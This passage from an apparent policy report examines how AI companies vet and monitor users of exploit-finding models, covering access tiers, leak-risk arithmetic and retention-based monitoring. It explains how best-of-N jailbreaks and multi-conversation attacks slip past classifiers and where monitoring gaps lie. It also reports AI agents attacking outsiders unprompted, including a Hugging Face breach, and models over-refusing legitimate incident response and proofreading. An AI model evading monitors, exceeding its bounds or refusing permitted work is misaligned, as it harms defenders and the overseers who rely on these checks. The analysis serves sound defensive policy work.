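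In two other efforts, the finder does the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that reports a flaw only after checking it and preparing a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and the service reported the figure itself, but it suggests that maintainers fix far more flaws when somebody else has assessed them first. TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic has also set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching. The credits pay for the use of AI, but the person deciding whether to accept a patch may still be an unpaid volunteer.

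Many organisations are also slow to install patches. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% applied patches monthly or more often, and many cited staff shortages or the cost of stopping the machines. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that faster discovery of flaws could leave such operators further behind.

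Attackers can act quickly once flaws are public. VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, after its flaws became public in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks on five of those flaws began within 24 hours. Clinics that run such software probably need help with updates more than access to a model that finds further flaws.

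### What outsiders can learn about the model

Some outsiders need access to check the developer's claims about its model, even though they don't fix flaws themselves. The AI Security Institute did this with a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its corporate range requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a skilled human attacker about 14 hours, according to *Policy Pulse*. This tests whether a model can follow a long plan. Earlier models did this badly, losing track of what they had done and repeating approaches that had already failed.

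Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and with so few attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never got beyond 22. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, but the tests had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The institute planned to add them, along with the security software that companies use to spot intruders. The model at first failed a second range that simulated industrial equipment, though the institute later reported that it had completed both ranges, according to Anthropic's May update. On the other hand, the scores may understate what an attacker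 with a larger budget could achieve. In one set of tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

University researchers provided another check by building ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities on which OpenAI later compared its cyber models. Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, while most other models managed fewer than 15. The researchers also noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up. This matters to customers who rely on Opus 4.7 to judge which bugs are dangerous. ExploitGym was not fully independent, since Anthropic supported its development and three AI companies helped run their models on it.

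Outsiders can also work out how to detect attacks by these models. A security company could run one against its own test network, record the traces it leaves and write rules that look for them. As with Litvak's search for traces of free hacking tools, this might expose real attackers, but Glasswing has shown few results of this kind so far. Anthropic's example of other defensive work in May was that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after somebody took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That work does not help anyone recognise an attack by Mythos Preview.

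### The cost of being refused

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. A malicious dataset had run code on one of its machines, and the intruder had used that foothold to collect passwords and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker was an AI agent system that took many thousands of separate actions, far more than a person could comfortably read through. (It turned out to be OpenAI's, running out of bounds in an internal test.)

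Hugging Face tried to have commercial models analyse the logs from its breach, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. In its account of the breach, the company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It then analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

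Willison, a software developer, argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may make them less safe. An attacker can use an open-weight model or jailbreak a hosted one, but a victim who follows the rules is refused help. Claude Fable 5 refused to proofread Willison's article and passed the job to a weaker model.

This is one incident, and an open-weight model was good enough in the end. But Hugging Face's business is running AI models, and a hospital in the same position probably could not set up a large model during a breach. The responders wanted help understanding an attack that had already happened, which is much less dangerous than asking for a new exploit. Safeguards could allow more of this work, although an attacker can paste in the same material and claim to be investigating. An access programme addresses this by checking who is asking, but it only helps organisations that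 join before they are attacked or can get approval within hours.

### Who gets to compete?

Security companies have traditionally competed on staff, data and infrastructure. Now they also need access to the best models, and the AI companies decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits the developer, which can limit the risk of misuse and still sell an expensive product.

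The first partners were mostly large technology firms. They included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and compete with many smaller companies that had no access. IAPS noted that makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, appeared to be missing. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so an independent researcher with access might not have been able to afford a serious search.

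Madhavi Singh argued on the website ProMarket that Glasswing might break American antitrust law. According to *Policy Pulse*, she reasoned that the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and that competing companies were sharing information through the programme while it kept their rivals out.

The usual answer is that a company may choose its own customers, which courts generally allow. They judge most agreements between companies by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Anthropic can point to a safety reason for starting small, and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called the limited release "responsible". If Anthropic alone decides who gets access, the arrangement looks like ordinary selling, but if existing partners could help keep a competitor out, Singh's case would be far stronger.

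In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, all of which had to meet its security requirements first. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools. The expansion weakens the complaint about exclusion, though the early partners had already had two months to search their code and build products. Nobody has published evidence of how much business they gained from that head start.

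### How much risk does each new user add?

Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year that someone compromises one of its accounts. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Organisations | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average number of compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 20 |

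Nobody has measured the rate, so the 1% is only an illustration, and it may be too low for large partners. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because one careless supplier can expose even a model with few customers.

With hosted access, one compromise does not mean losing everything, so the risk depends on how many compromises to expect and how much damage each one does. The chance of at least one compromise is the wrong measure, and it makes a programme with 200 members look hopeless. A developer can reduce the damage by noticing the intruder quickly and by limiting what each account can do.

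In the next table, one unit of damage is the damage an intruder does in a day with an unrestricted account. The slow case uses 14 days, roughly how long the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview lasted.

| Organisations | Days until the developer closes the account | Share of harmful work the account allows | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | All | 7 |
| 200 | 14 | All | 28 |
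| 200 | 1 | All | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | A quarter | 0.5 |

On these numbers, 200 organisations with fast detection are less dangerous than 50 with slow detection. But the calculation overstates the benefit of fast detection because it spreads the damage evenly over time. An intruder who knows what to ask for might get the best exploits on the first day. If half of the 14 days' damage happened on the first day, 200 organisations with one-day detection would cause 14 units of damage, twice as much as 50 with slow detection. Limiting each account's permissions so that it could do only a quarter of the harmful work would cut that to 3.5. Such limits help from the first minute, so they are probably the better investment against a skilled intruder.

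The same calculation gives a rough test for admitting a new member. Each one adds expected harm equal to 1% of the damage from a compromised account, and should prevent at least that much. With unrestricted accounts and slow detection, the added harm is 0.14 units a year. With one-day detection and a quarter of the permissions, it falls to 0.0025 if damage is spread evenly, so even a far less useful member would be worth admitting. A water company that can repair its own control software should pass the test easily. A tenth company that wants to scan the same open-source libraries might not, since it would mostly add to the maintainers' queue.

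Sharing copies of the weights poses a different risk because the developer cannot shut off a copy. The first leak does nearly all the damage, so the chance of at least one leak is what matters, and it grows over time. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking each year, 50 copies give a 40% chance of a leak in the first year and 78% within three years. With 200 copies, the three-year figure is 99.8%. The quick leak of Meta's LLaMA suggests that the real risk may be higher.

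Each extra copy also adds less risk of a leak as the number of copies rises. The first 50 copies raise the yearly chance of a leak by 40 percentage points, but going from 150 to 200 raises it by only 9, because a leak is already likely. A developer that starts sharing weights therefore has less and less reason to stop. Researchers who need to study the weights directly can instead work on machines the developer controls, which adds a user without adding a copy.

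## How do developers decide who gets access?

An AI company that wants defenders to have an exploit-finding model needs a way to tell defenders from attackers and decide how much to trust each defender. In 2025, policy researchers developed a general method called *differential access*, which gives defenders more use of AI hacking skills than attackers can get. A developer using this method picks one of three approaches. *Promote Access* means offering a model openly, and perhaps paying or training defenders to use it. *Manage Access* means checking who the users are and giving the more trusted ones more freedom. *Deny by Default* means limiting the model to a few chosen defenders, who may have to work where the developer can supervise them.

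The choice depends first on the model's skill. The policy researchers recommend a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no security skill) through 4 (a human expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer tests the model on several kinds of work, such as finding flaws and avoiding detection, and uses the highest score as its overall rating. Deny by Default is meant for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state.

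The developer then judges possible users on two qualities. *Maturity* is how well an organisation can protect the model and put it to use. *Criticality* is how much an attack on the organisation would harm others. Apple and Microsoft score high on both and should come first. Many power and water companies are just as critical but have few security staff, so they need help along with access. Independent researchers have the skill, but few people depend on their systems. They are also numerous and hard to oversee, so the policy researchers expect them to lose access first if a new model is much more dangerous than the last.

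Judging applicants by the maturity of their security favours organisations that already defend themselves well. A water company with one IT administrator may need the model most yet have the weakest application for access. To address this, somebody else could run the model on the company's behalf. In the strictest version of this approach, a government or developer would use the model to test other organisations' defences and let almost nobody else use it directly.

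In these terms, Anthropic started with Deny by Default in April 2026 and had moved to Manage Access by October. OpenAI started with Manage Access for thousands of people, then added a model that very few of them could use.

### Anthropic: from chosen partners to applications

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. It named eleven launch partners, including Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Anthropic set the price for use beyond its free credits at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

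In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, choosing ones where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, so one repair could protect many users.

Anthropic also had a less powerful scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic split the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models to all three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

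| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, attack tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
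| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work | The same, plus proof of past security work | Authority to test such systems, and a list of the tasks Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
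| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

A login is phishing-resistant if a fake website cannot capture anything that works on the real one. Passkeys and physical security keys are phishing-resistant, but codes sent by text message are not. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins too and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

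Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen one works. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview with an API key had access for about two weeks. Weekly replacement might have halved that, unless they could have used the same flaw to get the next key. Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers are inconsistent on this point. Anthropic mentions weekly replacement in one place and turning API keys off altogether in another.

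The user caps limit how many logins somebody could steal. Administrators count towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within it. In the upper tiers, only people on the team named in the organisation's application can join.

Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic says it reviews applicants in collaboration with the US government, but does not explain whether officials can veto them. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic tells most new applicants that operate infrastructure that Defense Access suits them, and that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for Specialized Access. A power company that joined Glasswing in June therefore has much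 more freedom than a similar company would normally get by applying in October.

### OpenAI: more tiers for newer models

OpenAI gave far more people access early on. Its scheme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, had grown to thousands of verified users by April 2026, when OpenAI released a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*.

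By May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests about a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The first was for a working exploit with a page of documentation. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second was to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and offered safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built the attack and tried it on a local copy.

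In August OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. At launch it offered both to approved individuals and organisations, but it has since limited Red to businesses, with exceptions for a few individuals. Organisations with Red access must use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor login, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). Single sign-on gives staff one company login for all their tools, so the employer can cut off a departing employee in one step.

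| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Finding and testing exploitable flaws, checking fixes |
| Who may apply | Adults, organisations, governments | Businesses | Red organisations, with separate approval |
| Security controls | Hardware security keys for individuals | Single sign-on and multi-factor login | The same, plus a set-up that OpenAI verifies and a list of permitted network addresses |

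OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. It may ask about an organisation's security skills, its planned work and the account it will use, along with "verification or trust information". It weighs this information against the risk and considers whether the applicant can strengthen security for others. It does not list which certificates count, and its guide includes no user caps or target review times. OpenAI says that buying a contract does not guarantee access, which partly addresses the worry that sales staff will let large customers in.

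Approval for a tier does not cover every model equally. The next table shows when OpenAI reduces refusals.

| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
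| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to the same safeguards as the general public. To keep the reduced refusals on a newer general model, the user needs Red access, or at least an employer that has it. This fits differential access, in which the same user needs more vetting as models become more dangerous. Blue also becomes less useful with every release unless OpenAI later moves newer models down a tier.

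Anthropic instead gives every tier the same models but varies the work those models will do. Individuals on its lowest tier can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while those on OpenAI's lowest tier get fewer refusals only on older models. Anthropic's approach depends more on its safeguards, which have to separate permitted from forbidden work in every conversation. If someone bypasses the safeguards in OpenAI's Blue tier, they can do less harm because the models there are weaker.

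GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's most restricted model. According to TrustList, it costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. TrustList also cites a report that OpenAI plans to offer the model to all Red customers later.

### Getting the results without the model

Both companies also let organisations that cannot use a restricted model benefit from it indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who talk directly to the model, because they can try to steer it towards harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

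Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. The scan lists each flaw with its type, severity and a suggested fix. Customers cannot use Mythos through Claude Security for anything else, including writing exploits.

Claude Security's rules limit scans to code the customer owns, but a dishonest customer could submit someone else's code, use the list of flaws to find where to attack, and build the exploits with another model. It is still sensible for Claude Security to withhold exploit building, because Epoch AI found that this was where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead over other models.

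Security firms can also act as go-betweens. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme whose members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and the specialist testing firm SpecterOps. The partners use the models in their products and services. Their customers receive the results, but only the partners have access to the models.

Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and constrained products, and approves each one separately. In a *managed service*, staff at the firm offering it run the model and review what the customer receives. In a *constrained product*, the customer uses a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Constrained products can use only Defense Access. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

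For a water company with one IT administrator, access through an approved security provider is probably more useful than its own account, because the provider also supplies the staff. But the company then depends on whichever providers the AI companies have approved, some of which are the large firms that already dominate the security market.

### Three applicants

Some bug hunters work alone, earning rewards from companies that invite outsiders to test their products. To get Anthropic's Defense Access, they need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone for taking a live selfie. The process should take about two days. Independent bounty work counts as internal use, so it needs no second approval.

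The bug hunter can then use Mythos 5.2 to confirm that a flaw is real. In April, only Glasswing members could use its weaker predecessor. But developing attack tools and full exploits requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. This gives employees of testing firms an advantage in bounty programmes that pay more for a working exploit.

To get access from OpenAI, a bug hunter must be at least 18 and sign in with a hardware security key. Blue access would reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra or any of the 6.1 or 6.2 models. Individuals cannot apply for Red access, so a bug hunter could get it only through an exception or by working for an approved company.

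Now suppose two people run a small penetration testing firm. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, the firm can show any one of several credentials in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue
- a testing accreditation
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a listing as one of the bodies that assign CVE numbers

A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. If only one of the two founders has a certificate, the firm does not qualify this way. Credit for a single flaw would qualify it instead, so the route through published work is much easier for a small, skilled firm.

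Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems, though. To test clients' systems, which is its business, the firm needs a second approval for a managed service, which should take about a week. The two reviews can overlap, because Anthropic grants a lower tier while it considers the higher one, and any tier is enough to apply for a managed service. If the reviews run on schedule, the firm could be testing clients' systems within about two weeks, but Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late.

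OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to this firm. They let Daybreak users test systems with the owner's explicit authorisation, which is how a penetration test works. But they also bar the use of Daybreak for customer-facing work and direct firms that want to do such work to the partner programme. A firm could read this as allowing client tests as long as the client never uses the model, but it would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

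The third applicant is a regional power-grid operator. Its security staff can get Defense Access quickly, with no fixed limit on users, and use it to investigate break-ins and assess flaws. If the operator has its own red team, it can apply for Red Team Access by submitting its entry in the industry's official register, proof of its security programme, details of the team and confirmation that someone with authority approves every test in advance. If it relies on outside testers, those testers have to apply instead.

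The operator would need Specialized Access to attack its own control systems with the fewest restrictions. It would have to explain which tests it cannot run in the Red Team tier, and the US government would take part in the review. Operators in other countries may therefore have to describe the weak points of their grids in a process that involves a foreign government, and some will reasonably decide not to apply.

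OpenAI would consider the operator for Blue or Red, and perhaps GPT-6 Cyber. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical help and partnerships for essential services around the world. The training and help may matter more than the access, because many operators of industrial equipment install patches too rarely to quickly fix the flaws a model finds.

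### What vetting can prove

A photo ID and a live selfie are good evidence that the applicant is the person on the document. Business registration shows that a company exists, and an email address at its domain suggests that the applicant works there. The ID and selfie check would have helped against the intruder who requested Cobalt Strike from a real police email address, because the intruder would have had trouble matching the photo on the ID.

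Evidence of past work is less reliable than it was. A CVE credit used to show that somebody at the firm could find a flaw in real software. Now a person with little skill may earn one within weeks with help from an ordinary AI model. Certificates from supervised exams are more reliable, but they show only what somebody could do on the day of the exam.

Much of the account security also depends on trust. Anthropic asks organisations to *attest* to their controls, which means formally declaring that they are in place. Anthropic can check or enforce a few of these itself, such as the expiry of API keys, but it cannot easily see whether a small firm ran background checks or controls the traffic leaving its laptops. OpenAI goes further for GPT-6 Cyber and verifies an organisation's security set-up before turning on access.

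Documents can't prove what an applicant intends to do. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold exploits to a Russian broker, would have had excellent references. Background checks find only recorded offences, so they miss people who have never been caught and people whose circumstances change after approval.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them mean harm. Even a fairly good check, one that turns away 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones, would admit 10 malicious applicants and reject 990 honest ones.

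| | Malicious applicants | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 9,900 |
| Turned away by the first check | 90 | 990 |
| Admitted after the first check | 10 | 8,910 |
| Turned away by a second check | 5 | 891 |
| Admitted after both checks | 5 | 8,019 |

In an invented example, the first check turns away 11 honest people for every malicious one. The second stops half of the remaining attackers and a tenth of the remaining honest users, and turns away 178 honest people for every malicious one. A second check will usually turn away more honest people per attacker than the first, because the attackers who pass the first are the ones best at looking honest. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the harm one attacker could do, which is a good reason for light checks on a tier with limited permissions and heavy checks on the tiers that allow exploits.

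Vetting is weakest at establishing whether a user has authority over a particular target. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access depends on knowing who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A user's identity needs checking only occasionally, but the target and the authorisation can change with every job. In OpenAI's React example, the second request contained only an instruction and a web address, so it could have come from the site's owner or from somebody trying to break into the site.

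Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rely on users' promises that their tests are authorised. Anthropic's in-house red teams confirm that somebody will authorise each test in advance, and Daybreak users agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This training should prevent the model from accidentally entering a neighbouring system, but it does not help if a user knowingly includes systems they have no permission to test.

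The companies could demand more proof that users have permission to attack live targets. Anthropic already asks customers who use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds to run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. A red team could similarly prove control of a target by placing a code on the system it wants to test, and a testing firm's clients could do this on its behalf. The method would not work for source code, which anyone can copy, and it would slow down bug hunters, whose permission comes from a company's published rules. But it would catch vetted users who falsely claim permission to test a system. Without it, the developer has to find unauthorised attacks by monitoring what users do after approval.

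### Is the vetting fair?

Formal credentials favour people and firms that already have money and contacts. Security exams cost money, and only testers who have already had clients can provide client references. CHECK and FedRAMP, two of the three accreditations Anthropic gives as examples, are British and American government schemes respectively. The list is not exhaustive, but a tester in Nairobi has less reason than one in London to hold one of the listed accreditations.

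Anthropic has reduced this problem more than a typical licensing scheme would. Defense Access requires no certificate, and a small firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with one published finding. Applicants who fail can reapply after seven days. The stricter requirements for exploit development are easy to justify, because those accounts would be the most useful to a thief.

Choosing partners by the number of people affected steers access towards large countries and global companies, although suppliers in small countries can have users all over the world. When Anthropic chose its June partners, it favoured organisations whose failure could harm more than 100 million people. That figure was its estimate for most partners, not a minimum for joining. Norway's national grid could never reach it, however much Norwegians depend on the grid, because the country has fewer than six million people.

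Under an October version of the rules for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an organisation if its main business is not defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers the local legal environment and the risks that somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to provide access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

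These reasons have some merit. Under China's reporting rule, a Chinese company that used Mythos on its own network products would have to give the results to the state. The Trenchant case supports caution about firms that build exploits for governments. But many governments can compel companies to cooperate, including the US government, which helps review Specialized applicants. Rejecting applicants because of their country's laws also shuts out honest organisations that cannot change those laws.

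The harm from refusing organisations in excluded countries depends on what software they run. If a bank in one of these countries uses Windows and Linux, it benefits when approved organisations find flaws in them and the makers publish fixes. But nobody else will search the payment system its own programmers wrote. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, the bank could soon face attackers with such a model while it waits for permission to use one. Restricted products like Claude Security could help if the AI company sells them in that country.

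Applicants also have little recourse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a refused applicant can only apply again to the same company. Neither company's guide gives the number of refusals or breaks them down by country or size of firm. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could hear appeals, but six months after the launch Anthropic was still deciding who got access, and the US government was involved only at the top tier.

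## How is the model kept within bounds while approved users run it?

After approving a user, a developer can still block individual requests, keep records of what the user does and close the account. It needs these controls because an approved applicant may be dishonest, and because somebody may steal an honest user's login. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from causing harm by itself. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outsiders without being asked to.

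### What approved users still cannot do

In every tier of its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last ban catches only people who state such a purpose. The others are easier to enforce because honest security teams rarely need to do these things to live systems.

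For other security work, Anthropic sets its classifiers to let through what the user's tier permits. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so the filters on biology research stay on. The classifiers may also block work that an approved user's tier allows, and Anthropic is still trying to reduce these false alarms.

OpenAI removes the outer screening even in Daybreak Blue, its lower tier. The remaining safeguards are the model's trained refusals and the measures OpenAI lists: account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. GPT-5.6-Cyber has few trained refusals left, so with that model OpenAI relies heavily on detecting misuse after it has begun.

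Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and systems. A company that serves customers from an approved account without separate permission can lose its access. Without this rule, a software company could run its public help chatbot in the same workspace as its security team, and anyone using the chatbot would get the reduced safeguards. Companies that use Anthropic's developer console can keep customer traffic in a separate workspace. On the Team plan, the approval applies to every user, so a company must not serve customers from the same organisation account until Anthropic has approved the service or product for outside use.

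### Why developers keep records

A classifier that judges each request separately can miss an attack spread over several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question on its own could come from an ordinary administrator.

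Attackers can also keep trying until a classifier makes a mistake. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, they send hundreds of slight variations of a blocked request. If a classifier stops 99% of them and the attempts are independent, 300 variations give the attacker a 95% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A monitor that could check all 300 together would easily detect the attack.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites attacks like these as the reason the company keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. The rule took effect in June 2026 and mainly affected businesses that had *zero data retention*, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them.

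Automated systems search the records for signs of misuse. Anthropic's staff cannot read the records by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter shows each time they do. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. A month of records would have covered the two weeks of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, but if an intrusion went unnoticed for more than a month, Anthropic would already have deleted the earliest unflagged records of it, unless the law required it to keep them.

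### Monitoring when the customer keeps the data

Many regulated companies cannot easily let an AI developer store or read their records. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a bank may have to notify its customers and update contracts before another company can hold their data. A month of a security firm's penetration testing records could amount to a list of ways into its clients' systems, and a developer that kept such records for hundreds of firms would be an attractive target for thieves.

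Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a way to monitor use while the records stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop attacks or signs of a stolen login. Any alert goes to the customer to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to provide staff to do this.

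OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The customer can keep the records itself or store them with OpenAI under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that when the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity but none of the content. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer can check the alert against its own records and may show them to OpenAI if it appeals.

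| Arrangement | Where the records stay | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | No content, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The type and severity of an alert |
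| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | Flagged content |

Anthropic's system should work well when the customer is the victim, for example if an employee misuses the model or a thief uses a stolen login. It works much less well if the people running the customer's company misuse the model, because they receive the alerts. At a two-person testing firm, for example, whoever caused an alert could easily be the one investigating it.

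OpenAI learns from the alert that something may be wrong, but it may not learn much more. "Exploit development, high severity" could describe routine work for a red team with Daybreak Red access. To tell an authorised test from a real attack, OpenAI would probably need to know the target and see proof of permission, and the customer could decline to provide either.

In serious cases, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer, keep flagged content and have people read it. It calls this Safety Retention. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move to another model.

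Keeping each customer's records separate could also hide attacks that use several customers' accounts, because each monitor might cover only a small, innocent-looking part of the activity. Private Safety Processing could partly address this if OpenAI compares the alerts it receives, though OpenAI would have to compare them without seeing the conversations. Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

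These systems were also slow to arrive. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its version with early customers in August. OpenAI later added it to its list of data controls. Anthropic's version was still unavailable in late November. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. Some users with reduced safeguards on Anthropic's strongest cyber model therefore leave no stored records to search. For the public Fable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the real-time classifiers keep running under such exemptions, but those classifiers can miss an attack spread over many requests.

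### Sharing the results instead of the model

A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving customers findings or patches without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic does this with Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. Customers who ask Claude to help implement a fix use whichever models they already have, and Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every patch.

This suits work that a company repeats often and can define in advance, such as scanning its code before a release, suggesting patches or sorting security alerts. The company doesn't need an expert in directing the model. A thief who steals an employee's login can use the scanner but can't ask the model to write exploits, although the login could still expose the company's unfixed flaws.

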